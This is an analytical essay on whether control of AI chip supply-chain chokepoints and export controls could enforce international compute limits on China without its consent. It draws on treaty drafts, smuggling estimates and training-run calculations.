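# Arguments that control of AI chokepoints cannot replace Chinese consent to limits on AI

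## What chokepoints, coverage and consent mean

Some proposals would ban training, releasing or using artificial intelligence (AI) systems above a set level of capability or computing power. These systems need chips that depend on a few firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, so the governments with power over those firms might be able to impose a limit worldwide, including in China. Others argue that controlling the chips cannot replace China's consent.

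A rule of this kind is an *AI limit*. A *chokepoint* is a step in the AI supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that they can deny others access to it.

### The supply chain of AI chips

The leading designers of AI chips outside China are the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. They depend on specialised design software from Cadence and Synopsys, and the think tank MacroPolo counts that software among the industry's chokepoints. A lithography machine then uses light to print the chip's design onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. According to MacroPolo, one machine costs over $150 million and takes 18 months to build.

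Fabrication turns the wafers into working processors. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, does about 90% of this work at the advanced end, by the estimate of the research group Epoch AI. MacroPolo names Samsung as the only other firm that can make chips at 5 nanometres and below at scale, and places SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, at 7 nanometres. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing; a smaller one means denser circuits.)

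The processor also needs a steady flow of data from stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the supply of HBM. TSMC then packages processor and memory together on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), China was a major buyer of HBM in 2024 until new American controls closed that market.

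Memory and packaging are chokepoints more specific to AI chips than fabrication is. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four American designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies, because phones and personal computers draw on the same factories. A government that wanted to stop AI chip production could withhold memory or packaging without affecting most other electronics.

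Data centres are at the end of the chain. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), and one H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

No single state controls all these steps. The United States reaches foreign firms partly through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. It has also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with its own, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that differences remain. Anyone who refers to "the states that control the chokepoints" is therefore assuming that those states will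 keep cooperating.

### American chip controls since 2022

The United States has used these chokepoints against China since October 2022, but not to enforce a limit on AI. Its stated aims have been to keep its lead and slow China's progress, and the controls do not limit what American firms may build. They are still the closest thing to a test of using chokepoints to enforce an AI limit.

| Date | Step |
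|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment to make them. Nvidia brings out modified versions for China, the A800 and H800. |
| October 2023 | The department widens its technical thresholds to catch the A800 and H800. Nvidia follows with the H20. |
| December 2024 | The department adds China-wide controls on HBM and on advanced packaging equipment, and puts 140 more Chinese and China-linked entities on its list of restricted buyers. |
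| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with three tiers of countries. |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will drop the rule. |
| July 2025 | The department lifts a new licence requirement on chip-design software after China agrees to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. |
| August 2025 | The department approves sales of the H20, which it had restricted that spring, in return for 15% of the proceeds. |
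| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the H200, a stronger chip. |
| January 2026 | The department replaces its presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. |

Under the January 2026 arrangement, chips from Taiwan go first to the United States, where an outside laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25% import tariff, and only then to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The arrangement also caps the volume at half of what American customers buy, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calculated that China could still acquire computing power equal to nearly 900,000 H200s, including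 AMD's comparable chips (CNAS 2026).

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then, Beijing had itself restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

### The limits at issue

How much control a limit needs depends on what it forbids. One of the strictest limits would be a halt on *superintelligence*, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on its development until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent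 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival.

Their draft measures training runs in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips in one place, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Self-driving cars and other application-specific systems would remain legal. The ceiling is low enough that a Chinese company has already exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

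Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (first version 2023, revised 2025) sets a much higher ceiling. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any model's output, which was more than any system had used at the time, and a cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on the speed at which a model runs. Below the caps, developers would face legal liability, which would be heaviest for systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and lighter for those lacking one of the three, such as an autonomous but narrow driving system. The aim is to steer companies toward building tools instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

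A stricter rule could permit only narrow tools, but controlling chips is a poor way to enforce it. Whoever controls the hardware may be able to count operations, but cannot tell from the count whether the resulting system is narrow or general. Aguirre himself calls a computing limit a "somewhat blunt" way to prevent AGI. Enforcing a tools-only rule requires someone to examine the systems themselves, which is hard in a country that has not agreed to it.

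### Coverage and its three objects

*Coverage* is the share of the relevant chips, chip production or computing access controlled by the states enforcing a limit. Each of the three requires a different kind of control.

New production is the easiest to limit, because the enforcing states can withhold machines, memory or finished chips before a sale. To limit installed chips, someone has to find and inspect them, or the maker has to have built in remote control. Aguirre favours remote control, under which a chip could report its location or run only while it keeps receiving fresh permission. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would work on chips whose location is unknown, since an owner could decline to update the chip's software. Installed chips are also hard to count. Epoch AI assigns chips to the country of the company that owns them, not the country where they are located, and leaves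 smuggled chips out of its Chinese total.

Rented access means using someone else's chips over a network. ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips in third countries, according to Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026). The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that supplying computing capacity this way is not an export, so American controls did little to restrict the practice until a new rule in November 2026, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

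An invented case shows how much coverage of the three can differ. Suppose a coalition wants to enforce a limit on Norland, a state outside it. All figures are in H100e.

| Object | Total | Under coalition control | Coverage | Outside control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed worldwide | 20 million | 18 million | 90% | 2 million, all in Norland |
| New production per year | 10 million | 9.7 million | 97% | 300,000, all in Norland |
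| Capacity that Norland's firms rent abroad | 1 million | 200,000 | 20% | 800,000 |

The million rented chips are among the 18 million in the top row. The coalition knows where those chips are and could inspect them, but it has no rule about who may use most of them.

An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, each chip delivers about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a run that reaches Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP takes about 290,000 chips. Norland makes enough chips in a single year for such a run, even though coverage of new production is 97%, and its installed chips could support nearly seven at once. A run that reaches the treaty draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would take about 290 chips over the same period.

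This is why Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only on their share. The number needed also falls over time. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation required for a given capability by a factor of three each year, which would lower the number from 290,000 chips to about 11,000 after three years. The share still matters for estimating how far ahead the coalition's own developers would be if they chose to race.

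### Four levels of consent

*Consent* is China's agreement to be bound by a limit, as distinct from an inability to exceed it. It can take several forms, which require quite different things of Beijing.

The weakest form of consent is *acquiescence*, in which China signs nothing but does not try to exceed the limit or defeat the controls behind it. Aguirre's example of restraint without any outside barrier is that armies have chosen not to breed cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could. Acquiescence can end without notice, and outsiders have few ways to confirm that it continues.

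*Signature* is a public commitment, which gives a government more to lose by breaking it but does not reveal a breach. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. That suspicion is the reason for *verified compliance*, in which China lets others check that it is keeping its commitment. Their draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to chips, at least at first, and includes interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

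The most demanding level is *help in enforcing the limit on others*. China would refuse chips to countries outside the agreement and join in sanctions against violators. The treaty draft relies heavily on this help. The United States and China would be the initial members of its governing council, and the drafters count on them to work together to bring other states in or suppress their projects. China need not reach the levels in order. It could refuse to sell chips to third countries while keeping inspectors out of its own data centres.

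Coverage is a *substitute* for consent if it keeps a limit in force without China's agreement, and a *complement* if it does so only with that agreement. Aguirre mostly treats it as a complement. He thinks that China and the United States must each decide not to build superintelligence, and says that major powers have seldom been prevented from developing a technology they strongly wanted. But he also thinks that once a legal limit exists, checking compliance would require cooperation from only a handful of large companies. On that view, coverage replaces much of the inspection that China would otherwise have to accept, but not its consent to the limit itself.

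### The general argument

The case for the necessity of Chinese consent has a common skeleton:

1. An AI limit fails if one capable state can exceed it.
2. China can exceed the limit, or soon could.
3. Coverage does not remove that ability at an acceptable cost.
4. The limit therefore needs China's consent.

The opening premise rests on the fear that superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, so that one violator would be enough to cause the harm. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. The premise is much weaker for a limit with a local purpose, such as protecting a country's own consumers from unreliable systems, because such a limit can work despite violations abroad. The premise is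 also too strong as worded, since a state that can exceed a limit may not want to. A more accurate version is that the limit fails if a state can exceed it and chooses to, but acquiescence then already counts as a form of consent.

"Soon" in the second premise has to mean soon relative to how long the limit must last. Bresnick, who favours strict controls, calls them a delaying tactic. A three-year delay might be enough for a short pause, but it would not sustain the treaty draft's halt, which could last decades.

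Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Chips that China already has, chips that it makes, and *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are reasons to think that coverage leaves the ability in place. The danger of provoking a race or a conflict and the complaint that a limit imposed without China would be illegitimate both concern the drawbacks of removing that ability. Someone who rejects the complaint about legitimacy can still accept the premise because of the chips.

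The conclusion is that the limit needs China's consent to work, not that China is likely to give it. Anyone who accepts all three premises must expect the limit to fail if China refuses.

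## The case that covering the chokepoints is enough

The opposing view is that a coalition controlling enough of the world's chips can enforce an AI limit against states that never agreed to it. Its most detailed defence comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty draft. Critics of the draft object that a halt binds only the states that join. The others could carry on, and the members would then have given up their lead for nothing, which is a reason not to join in the first place. MIRI answered them in a post of November 2025, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

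MIRI agrees with critics that countries outside the coalition could build superintelligence themselves, host research that is illegal in member states, hire away researchers, and undercut companies that bear the costs of compliance. The coalition would have to watch every outsider, which is expensive while it has few members. MIRI still thinks partial membership can work, because a coalition that controls the chips, the factories and the cloud services could deter most forbidden projects, detect those that went ahead anyway, and disrupt any that came close to superintelligence.

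### Deter, detect and disrupt

Most of the deterrence comes from limiting non-members' access to hardware. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would refuse by default to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Members could trade chips with each other fairly freely, but each transfer of equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guesses that about three factories make the processors for all AI chips, which would let inspectors track everything leaving them.

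MIRI adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's existing stock would lose its value. But the draft also bans research into better AI chips, and old chips become obsolete only when better ones appear. If the halt worked, an outsider's stock would lose value only as the chips wore out.

Members would have to gather their own chips too. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would register its large clusters and open them to inspection. Inspection would also stop outsiders from renting chips for forbidden training, because inspectors would check what each cluster was doing, regardless of who was paying for it.

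Outside the coalition, detection would depend on satellites, electricity use, intelligence work and informers, to whom members would offer asylum. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100e. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Yet they estimate, assuming fast low-precision arithmetic, that 1,000 H100e could reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and 100 H100e could do it in under four months. Intelligence services might therefore miss a cluster that could break the limit. Police and inspectors help to close this gap inside member states, but elsewhere the coalition would have little beyond spying and the sellers' records.

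Better methods let a small cluster do the work of a large one, so controlling hardware is not enough. The draft therefore forbids members to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish research that advances toward superintelligence, and MIRI wants the ban to apply to their citizens abroad. A researcher who emigrated to continue such work would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer fields. The number of people to watch is modest, since Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000.

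MIRI would rather have outside countries join the coalition than police them. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and the founding powers would pay much of the early cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to supervised chips, and members would ban imports of AI services developed in those countries.

If a state still pursued superintelligence, the penalties would rise from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or destroying its hardware. Force would be a last resort. Whoever used it would have to state publicly its target and what would end the attack, and other members would agree not to retaliate. MIRI cites as precedents Iran, whose nuclear programme foreign governments have repeatedly sabotaged, and North Korea, which came under heavy sanctions after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But North Korea built nuclear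 weapons anyway, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and one such case would be enough to defeat a halt on superintelligence.

The scheme is still persuasive against most countries. Suppose a state with no chip industry owns 2,000 AI chips and refuses to join. It could break the draft's ceiling within a week, but Scher and colleagues deliberately set that ceiling below the scale at which they expect danger. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 290,000 chips. The state could not buy that many from members, make them itself or rent them unobserved, and a data centre of that size uses about as much electricity as a small city. The coalition would have plenty of time to notice and respond.

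### The Secure Chips Agreement

Another proposal depends on fewer governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that lacks adequate safeguards on AI development. An International AI Agency would write the safeguards and monitor compliance. A state that fell short could regain access by complying.

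The agreement needs the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear materials. Each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three. The controls could also be narrow, because the relevant chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips.

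Belfield would begin with a registry of chips. Reports from six companies might be enough to compile it. Audits would come next, followed by hardware features that could verify a chip's location or disable the chip remotely. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only at the last stage.

The producers would have selfish reasons to take part. Once they regulate their own developers, they will not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by leaving them unregulated. Covering the chokepoints makes the consent of the haven's government unnecessary, because it cannot get the chips.

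Belfield concedes that denial will lead countries to smuggle chips, look for methods that need less computation, and build their own supply chains. He replies that existing export controls already create these incentives, that smuggling is small in scale, and that a self-sufficient Chinese supply chain is years if not decades away.

Belfield's reply on smuggling now looks too confident. A year later, Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Belfield also accepts that big gains in efficiency, or in training across scattered sites, would greatly weaken the case for his proposals. In December 2025, a MIRI analysis suggested that the computation needed for a given capability might fall sixtyfold each year for developers catching up with others. The draft treaty's estimate is threefold.

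Belfield's argument is also hard to use in support of a fixed limit. He says that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they improve so quickly that a country cut off from new ones cannot compete at the frontier. This shows that an outsider would fall behind, but a country years behind the leaders can still cross a line that they crossed long ago. Belfield expects regulatory thresholds to rise as AI advances, so for his purposes it is enough that the outsider stays behind. A halt depends on whether the outsider can reach the dangerous level at all.

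### Whether either argument reaches China

MIRI's scheme makes China a founding member with a veto on the governing council, and every monitored training run would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. The related *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also reserves a seat for China, on a larger council of 15 members.

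MIRI's claims about countries outside the coalition depend on China's membership. MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. It says no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware as long as the coalition includes China, the United States and their close allies. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a country that is already trying to copy each step of the supply chain. MIRI also expects that better methods would take many years to cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, but it is describing a state that has little computing power of its own.

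| Tool | Against a small outsider | Against China as an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Export denial | It has no chip industry to fall back on. | It has a chip industry and is expanding it. |
| Chip consolidation | Few chips escape inspection. | Every chip on Chinese soil escapes inspection. |
| Ban on assistance | Most of the experts it needs live in member states. | It has many experts at home. |
| Inducements and sanctions | It depends on trade with the United States, China or both. | It has a huge market of its own and could support other outsiders. |
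| Sabotage and force | Retaliation would probably be limited. | Members would be attacking a nuclear power. |

A ban on helping outsiders would have little effect on China, which already employs so many of the experts it needs. To estimate the number of leading researchers, Scher and colleagues added up the people credited on six major models and got 2,708. The three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2) accounted for 544 of these, or a fifth.

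MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that the scheme would work against China. It compares the proposed treaty to the Second World War alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union, rivals that joined forces against a greater danger. It argues that some powerful actors will want superintelligence too much to be deterred by threats, so the coalition must make building it impossible. If the Chinese government were one of those actors, the coalition would have to physically prevent it from building superintelligence.

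Even after joining, China would have to keep consenting. The draft lets a member withdraw on 12 months' notice, during which it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit this would be hard to enforce. They suggest the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, but China would have to agree to that too.

Belfield's agreement does not need China as a member. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, given the hostility between the two countries, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and fears of espionage. But an agreement on exports does not affect the chips China already owns, and withholding equipment can only slow the growth of a Chinese chip industry. Belfield relies on a forecast that this industry will remain far behind, which the agreement does not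 guarantee.

The two proposals together support the conclusion that if China and the chip-producing states all enforce a limit, they can probably hold countries with few chips and no chip industry to it without those countries' consent. The opening premise of the general argument, that one capable state can defeat a limit, then applies to very few states. Neither proposal shows whether the producers could hold China to a limit without its consent. MIRI considers a halt by the United States alone, but it does not work through the case of an allied coalition that halts and also cuts China off.

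### The argument without China

For chokepoints to replace Chinese consent, all the following would have to be true:

1. The producer states obey the limit themselves and keep cooperating for as long as it lasts.
2. China's installed chips are too few for a dangerous training run, or the coalition can disable them.
3. China cannot make, smuggle or rent enough chips to make up the shortfall.
4. Chinese developers cannot get around the shortage with better methods or by building on published models.
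5. Other countries do not turn to China for the chips and AI services that the coalition refuses them.

If China could still assemble a dangerous project, covering the chokepoints would not be enough, because the coalition would also have to find the project and stop it at an acceptable risk.

The longer the limit has to last, the more demanding these premises become. If a dangerous run takes *N* chips today and the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the run will take *N*/*r*^*T* chips after *T* years, and China's usable stock must stay below that number. If *N* is the 290,000 chips needed for 10^27 FLOP in 100 days and *r* is 3, as the treaty draft estimates, China would have to have fewer than about 1,200 usable chips after five years and fewer than five after ten. If *r* were 60, the threshold would fall to about 4,800 chips after one year.

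These figures probably overstate the problem. Past improvements came from researchers worldwide who had growing amounts of computing power for experiments. Chinese researchers working alone on a shrinking stock of chips would presumably make slower progress. But the trend would have to slow a great deal before a limit lasting decades became plausible. The case for proceeding without China is much stronger for a pause of a year or two, or for a limit on systems that need far more than 10^27 FLOP.

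Belfield comes closest to holding this version, since he would build the whole regime among American allies and keep the best chips from China. But he wants those allies to keep developing AI, through a joint American-led project that would train frontier systems, possibly up to AGI. He expects the project eventually to need arms-control-style verification to reassure adversaries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants to deny China chips, but according to Quartz he favours regulation that buys time without freezing progress.

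People who do want to freeze progress generally want China to take part. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, criticizes opponents for repeatedly attacking a unilateral pause that almost nobody supports. It quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which says China must sign any treaty, and the activist David Krueger, who wants the United States and China to agree to a conditional pause before it is extended to the rest of the world.

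## Chips China already owns or rents

Refusing to sell China more chips leaves it with the ones it has. Scher and colleagues point out that these chips could still train a dangerous system, even if newly produced chips soon far outnumbered them. Whether this defeats a coalition acting without China depends on how many chips China has and how many a forbidden training run would take.

### Estimates of the stock

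Published estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) has the narrowest count, which leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million H100 equivalents out of some 20 million. Epoch AI divides chipmakers' sales among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. By this count, all Chinese companies together own less than any one of the leading American cloud companies, and their share has been falling.

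ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, included both. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every route by which Chinese firms obtain computing power and arrives at 2.8 million H100e:

| Source of chips | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
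| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About 1.8 million H100e of this would be inside China. ChinaTalk rates the figure for legal purchases as the most reliable because the sellers publish accounts. It is less sure that Chinese-made chips perform as advertised, and it did not subtract chips that have burned out.

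A companion article calculated the total from how much the chips are used. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese AI services keep about 237,000 H100e running at any moment. If deployed chips are busy 55% of the time, those services need about 431,000, and training needs another 128,000. The article assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment and divided the sum by that share, which again gave 2.8 million. Assuming 30% or 10% instead gives 1.9 million or 5.6 million.

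The match between the two counts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation seems to adjust for idle chips twice. Applying the 55% figure adds idle chips to the total, and applying the 20% figure then adds them again. About 270,000 chips are running when training is averaged over the year, and dividing that number by 20% would give a total of about 1.4 million.

Chinese official figures are similar. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an industry conference figure of 788 exaFLOPS (788 × 10^18 operations per second) for national capacity in June 2025. This capacity, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, equals that of nearly 800,000 H100 chips. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article cited a government speech that gave 1,590 exaFLOPS for the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if the official used the same measure.

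### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing capacity, excluding rented chips. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of that capacity.

Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two estimates. For the first, it collected the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which involve nearly 300,000 H100e. It discounted them for false allegations and for shipments that never arrived, then scaled them up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000. The detection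 rate is the least certain input, since the evidence is consistent with rates from 10% to 80%.

CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The later estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are similar, but they do little to confirm the CNAS estimate because ChinaTalk used the CNAS number for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model of the resale market.

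Trade records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. Its earlier counts of owned and smuggled chips together imply a Chinese share of roughly 8%, so the methods broadly agree.

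A count of smuggled chips may overstate how useful they are. Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers could repair such a cluster. But some buyers need only a few chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of larger contracts.

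### How long a forbidden run would take

The length of a training run depends on the number of chips and their speed:

days = FLOP limit / (chips × effective FLOP per second × 86,400)

The final number is the number of seconds in a day. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. DeepSeek's own records suggest that this speed is realistic. According to ChinaTalk, the company disclosed that training DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built DeepSeek-R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours. At the assumed speed, that comes to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the treaty draft's estimate for R1.

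The table applies the formula to the treaty draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, assuming a world stock of 20 million H100 equivalents.

| Chips (H100e) | Share of world stock | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, the most the treaty draft leaves unmonitored | 0.00008% | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 29 days | 79 years |
| 128,000, ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese training | 0.6% | 5 hours | 226 days |
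| 300,000 | 1.5% | 2 hours | 96 days |
| 1.8 million, ChinaTalk's count inside China | 9% | 23 minutes | 16 days |

The bottom rows assume that the chips could all work on one model, which would be hard in practice. Low-precision arithmetic could shorten all these times by at most half.

If the United States and China are racing, China's small share of the world's chips is a serious handicap, because American developers can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projects that in 2026 China will own less than 5% as much computing capacity as the United States.

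Under a ceiling, the American advantage stops mattering because American developers have agreed not to use it. All that matters is whether China has enough chips to exceed the ceiling. To prevent a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP, the coalition would have to control all but about 290 of the world's 20 million H100e, or 99.9985% of them. Even the 56 chips that C4ADS traced to universities could finish a run of that size in about 17 months if someone brought them together.

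The argument is less secure at 10^27 FLOP. The coalition would still need coverage of about 98.5%, and China's domestic stock is several times larger than that would allow. But a run of about three months would take 300,000 H100e, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of what all Chinese developers use for training. Beijing would have to take chips away from commercial services and make different models of chip work together, probably across several sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. A determined government could probably do this, but it would be expensive, and foreign intelligence services would have a good chance of noticing.

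### Wear, obsolescence and better methods

Waiting for China's chips to wear out could take a coalition decades. Suppose China has 2 million H100e, receives no more, and loses 20% of what remains each year. After *T* years it would have 2 million × 0.8^*T*, which falls below 300,000 after about eight and a half years but does not reach 1,000 for about 34 years. Even if half the remaining chips failed every year, China would still have more than 1,000 after a decade.

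A loss of 20% a year corresponds to an average working life of five years. That may be too short, since Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). On the other hand, machines usually fail more often as they age, so the last chips might disappear much sooner than the 34 years implied by a constant rate. Even so, an owner who needs only 1,000 working chips out of 2 million can store some unused and strip others for parts. Wear could therefore help to enforce a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP after a decade or so, but would do little to enforce one of 10^24 FLOP.

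Obsolescence makes even less difference to a fixed ceiling. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that rate and China's stood still, a Chinese share of 10% would fall below 1% in three years. China would be much less competitive, but its H100s would work as fast as before. Obsolete chips cost more in electricity and space per operation, which might deter a company but probably not a government that considers the project vital.

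Better training methods can more than offset the loss of chips to wear. At the treaty draft's rate of threefold improvement a year, a stock that shrinks by 20% a year would still become 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times as capable each year. Its capability would fall only if China lost more than two-thirds of its chips each year, or if the yearly improvement slowed to below about 1.25-fold while losses stayed at 20%.

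A ceiling set in FLOP also becomes more permissive as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could complete that smaller run in 18 days. To keep the same capability out of reach, the coalition would have to lower its ceiling a hundredfold and detect much smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

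A single discovery can also produce roughly two years of average progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Foreign governments could not enforce the draft's ban on such research in Chinese laboratories.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more optimistic about controlling small numbers of chips. It proposes tracking every new AI chip from the factory through packaging to a controlled facility, and halting production in the worst case. Smuggling is easier when a violator needs fewer chips, but the paper finds no quantifiable cluster size at which tracking fundamentally fails. Such a system could stop foreign chips from adding to China's stock, but it would not remove the chips already there, and it could not track chips leaving Chinese factories unless China agreed.

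### Rented chips

Rented chips are a much weaker argument for needing Chinese consent, because the coalition can cut off access to them without entering China. Chinese firms have used them heavily. In December 2025 the technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate of about 2.5 H100e per B200, this one contract covered about 37,500 H100e.

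No public record shows how much computing power Chinese customers rent. King estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The lower figure comes from reported deals with Chinese customers. The upper figure is roughly the amount available for anyone to rent. To calculate it, King started with the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that offer no cloud services, and capacity reserved for leading American AI developers. King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure, which is within ChinaTalk's estimated range.

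ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use much of this capacity for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems mistaken, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with each other, but not with the customer. Alibaba and ByteDance already train models in Southeast Asia.

American rules also restricted buying chips more than renting them. The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted such chips in most other countries (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore have trouble buying an H200 for its own data centre in Malaysia, but could rent a more powerful chip in another company's data centre there.

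### The November 2026 rule

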